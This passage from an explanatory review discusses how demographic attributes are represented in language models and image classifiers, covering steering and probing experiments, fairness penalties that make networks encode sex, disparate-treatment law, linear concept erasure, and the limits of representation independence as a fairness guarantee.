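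In other models, Fuentes and Mueller (2026, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*) found that names signalling race and gender shifted the vectors along a direction for expertise, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. They computed this direction by subtracting the average vector of novices' statements from that of experts' statements. Adding it to the vectors of Gemma-2 2B raised the model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%.

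Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases in the representation. A simpler possibility is that the shifts were too small to change many yes-or-no answers. Artificially large shifts show that a direction can influence hiring, but they don't show that the natural differences do. The experiment may also have missed a modest gap in hiring rates. With 111 independent résumés per group and hiring rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be 6.7 percentage points, although using the same résumés for every group reduces it. In Llama-3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction does not relate to hiring in the same way in every model.

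Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, used linear probes for race to find neurons that push a model's vectors in the probes' directions. They asked models to guess patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Forcing neurons linked to explicit racial terms to act in the opposite direction corrected about 80% of these errors. Neurons linked to languages and countries were more active, but changing them had less effect. However, the task asked for a racial label, so the neurons linked to racial terms may mainly help the model produce that label. Hu and colleagues also warn that their method can miss neurons that contribute nonlinearly.

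### Face classifiers that equalise outcomes by recognising sex

A network can also use sex to make its decisions more equal. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained networks on CelebA photographs to predict labels such as "attractive" or "smiling". They added a penalty for unequal results:

λ × (average predicted probability in group 1 − average in group 0)²

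A larger λ pushes the network harder towards demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The researchers paired labels to predict with protected attributes, and for each of the 72 pairs they trained networks with 12 values of λ and probed their last layers with logistic regression. In 71 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ rose, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the network predicted attractiveness and the protected attribute was sex, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

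This happens because the penalty applies to the output, not to the vectors. If the final layer computes w·R + b, the two groups have the same average score whenever w is perpendicular to the difference between their average vectors, however large that difference is. Suppose a network trained without the penalty scores women 2 points higher than men on average. Training with the penalty can close the gap by adding 2 to every man's score, but this requires vectors that identify the men. An auditor who treated high probe accuracy as a sign of unfairness would therefore rank the networks with the most equal outcomes as the least fair.

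To test this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that uses sex openly. It has two outputs, or heads, computed from the same last-layer vector: f predicts the label and g predicts sex. The final score is

F = f + a₁g + a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are constants. Since both heads are linear, a single linear layer can replace them, and the result has the same architecture as an ordinary classifier.

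With suitable constants, this network matched the penalised networks' decisions about as closely as a penalised network retrained from a new random start did. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g from a penalised network's score recovered the decisions of a network trained without the penalty.

The researchers then replaced each person's value of g with the median for the other sex. For the most equal attractiveness classifiers, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network from a different random start. For the smiling classifiers, the penalty had only reduced the difference in positive rates from about 15 to 10 percentage points, and too few decisions changed to draw a conclusion.

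The 30% figure comes from the two-headed imitation, not the penalised network. Two networks can make nearly the same decisions in different ways, so the probe results and the close match support the explanation but don't prove it. Editing sex in the penalised network's own vectors would be a more direct test.

### The argument about disparate treatment

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a group. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests for people of different races or sexes, even as a remedy for past inequality. Lohaus and colleagues argue that some fairness methods do this in effect:

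1. Disparate treatment can rest on an inferred attribute. In *Hunt v. Cromartie*, for example, the plaintiffs argued that location had served as a proxy for race.
2. The two-headed network changes a person's score according to inferred sex, which amounts to using different cut-offs.
3. Courts accept evidence of systematically different treatment of people in similar situations. The penalised networks behave like the two-headed one, so the same reasoning applies to them.

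Legal scholars disagree about the premises. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that building non-discrimination into a system's initial design is legally safer than adjusting scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this view relies on not knowing how the trained system works. Deborah Hellman argues that disparate treatment depends on intent, so a decision-maker may sometimes use a protected attribute lawfully. Jason Bent takes the stricter view that using race in training together with any fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently.

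An employer could also deny that people with equal values of f are in similar situations. If f was trained on biased performance ratings, a woman and a man with the same score may not be equally qualified. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defence in narrow circumstances. They also say that the legal answer depends on the system and its data, and that EU law is more permissive of such corrections. Their evidence comes from celebrity photographs, so it applies to hiring only by analogy.

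Linear erasure adjusts scores in a similar way. LEACE replaces a vector x with x − δg(x), where δ is the difference between the group averages and g is a linear probe for the attribute. A final layer that gave the score w·x + b now gives

w·x + b − (w·δ)g(x)

This is the two-headed formula with a₁ = −w·δ. The same adjustment can have different effects, so the algebra alone can't answer the legal question. In the résumé tests, the candidates differed only in their names, so removing the influence of race made the model treat identically qualified candidates more equally. In the face classifiers, the adjustment gave different scores to men and women whom the unpenalised network had scored alike.

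### Independence and equal positive rates

A representation that is fully independent of the attribute would guarantee equal positive rates without any group-specific adjustment by later classifiers. If R is independent of Z, it has the same distribution in both groups. Any yes-or-no rule h that uses only R therefore satisfies

P(h(R) = 1 | Z = 1) = P(h(R) = 1 | Z = 0)

This holds for every downstream classifier, including nonlinear ones not yet trained, unless the classifier receives other information about the person.

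Linear guardedness gives a weaker guarantee, that the groups' average scores are equal under every linear predictor. Groups with equal averages can still pass a cut-off at very different rates. Ravfogel and colleagues also showed that a multiclass classifier can recover the attribute from guarded vectors.

Equal positive rates may also be the wrong aim, for example when a disease is more common in one group, as in the chest X-ray studies. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, add that methods for equalising groups often work by "levelling down", or making predictions worse for some or all groups.

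They also prove that if training and test data come from the same population, removing the attribute cannot be both *effective* and *harmless*. Removal is effective if it removes information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for predicting the label. The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps only information that helps with the task, so any information about sex that the network kept must have helped to predict the label, and removing it loses useful information.

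Real networks do not fully meet this assumption. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks only on past-tense sentences, yet the networks still encoded tense, and removing such unneeded information could be harmless. The theorem also measures harm against the recorded labels. If past managers undervalued women, a model may predict their decisions less accurately because it no longer copies their bias. Jones and colleagues accept that removal may help when the training data contain a bias that will be absent where the model is used.

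Even where equal rates are a reasonable goal, Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". Suppose half of the men and half of the women applying for a job are qualified. A representation records 1 for qualified men and 0 for other men, but for each woman it records the result of a coin toss, 1 or 0. The representation is independent of sex, so any classifier that uses only this number selects men and women at the same rate. An employer who hired everyone with a 1 would hire half of each group. All of the men hired would be qualified, but only half of the women hired would be, and half of the qualified women would be turned away.
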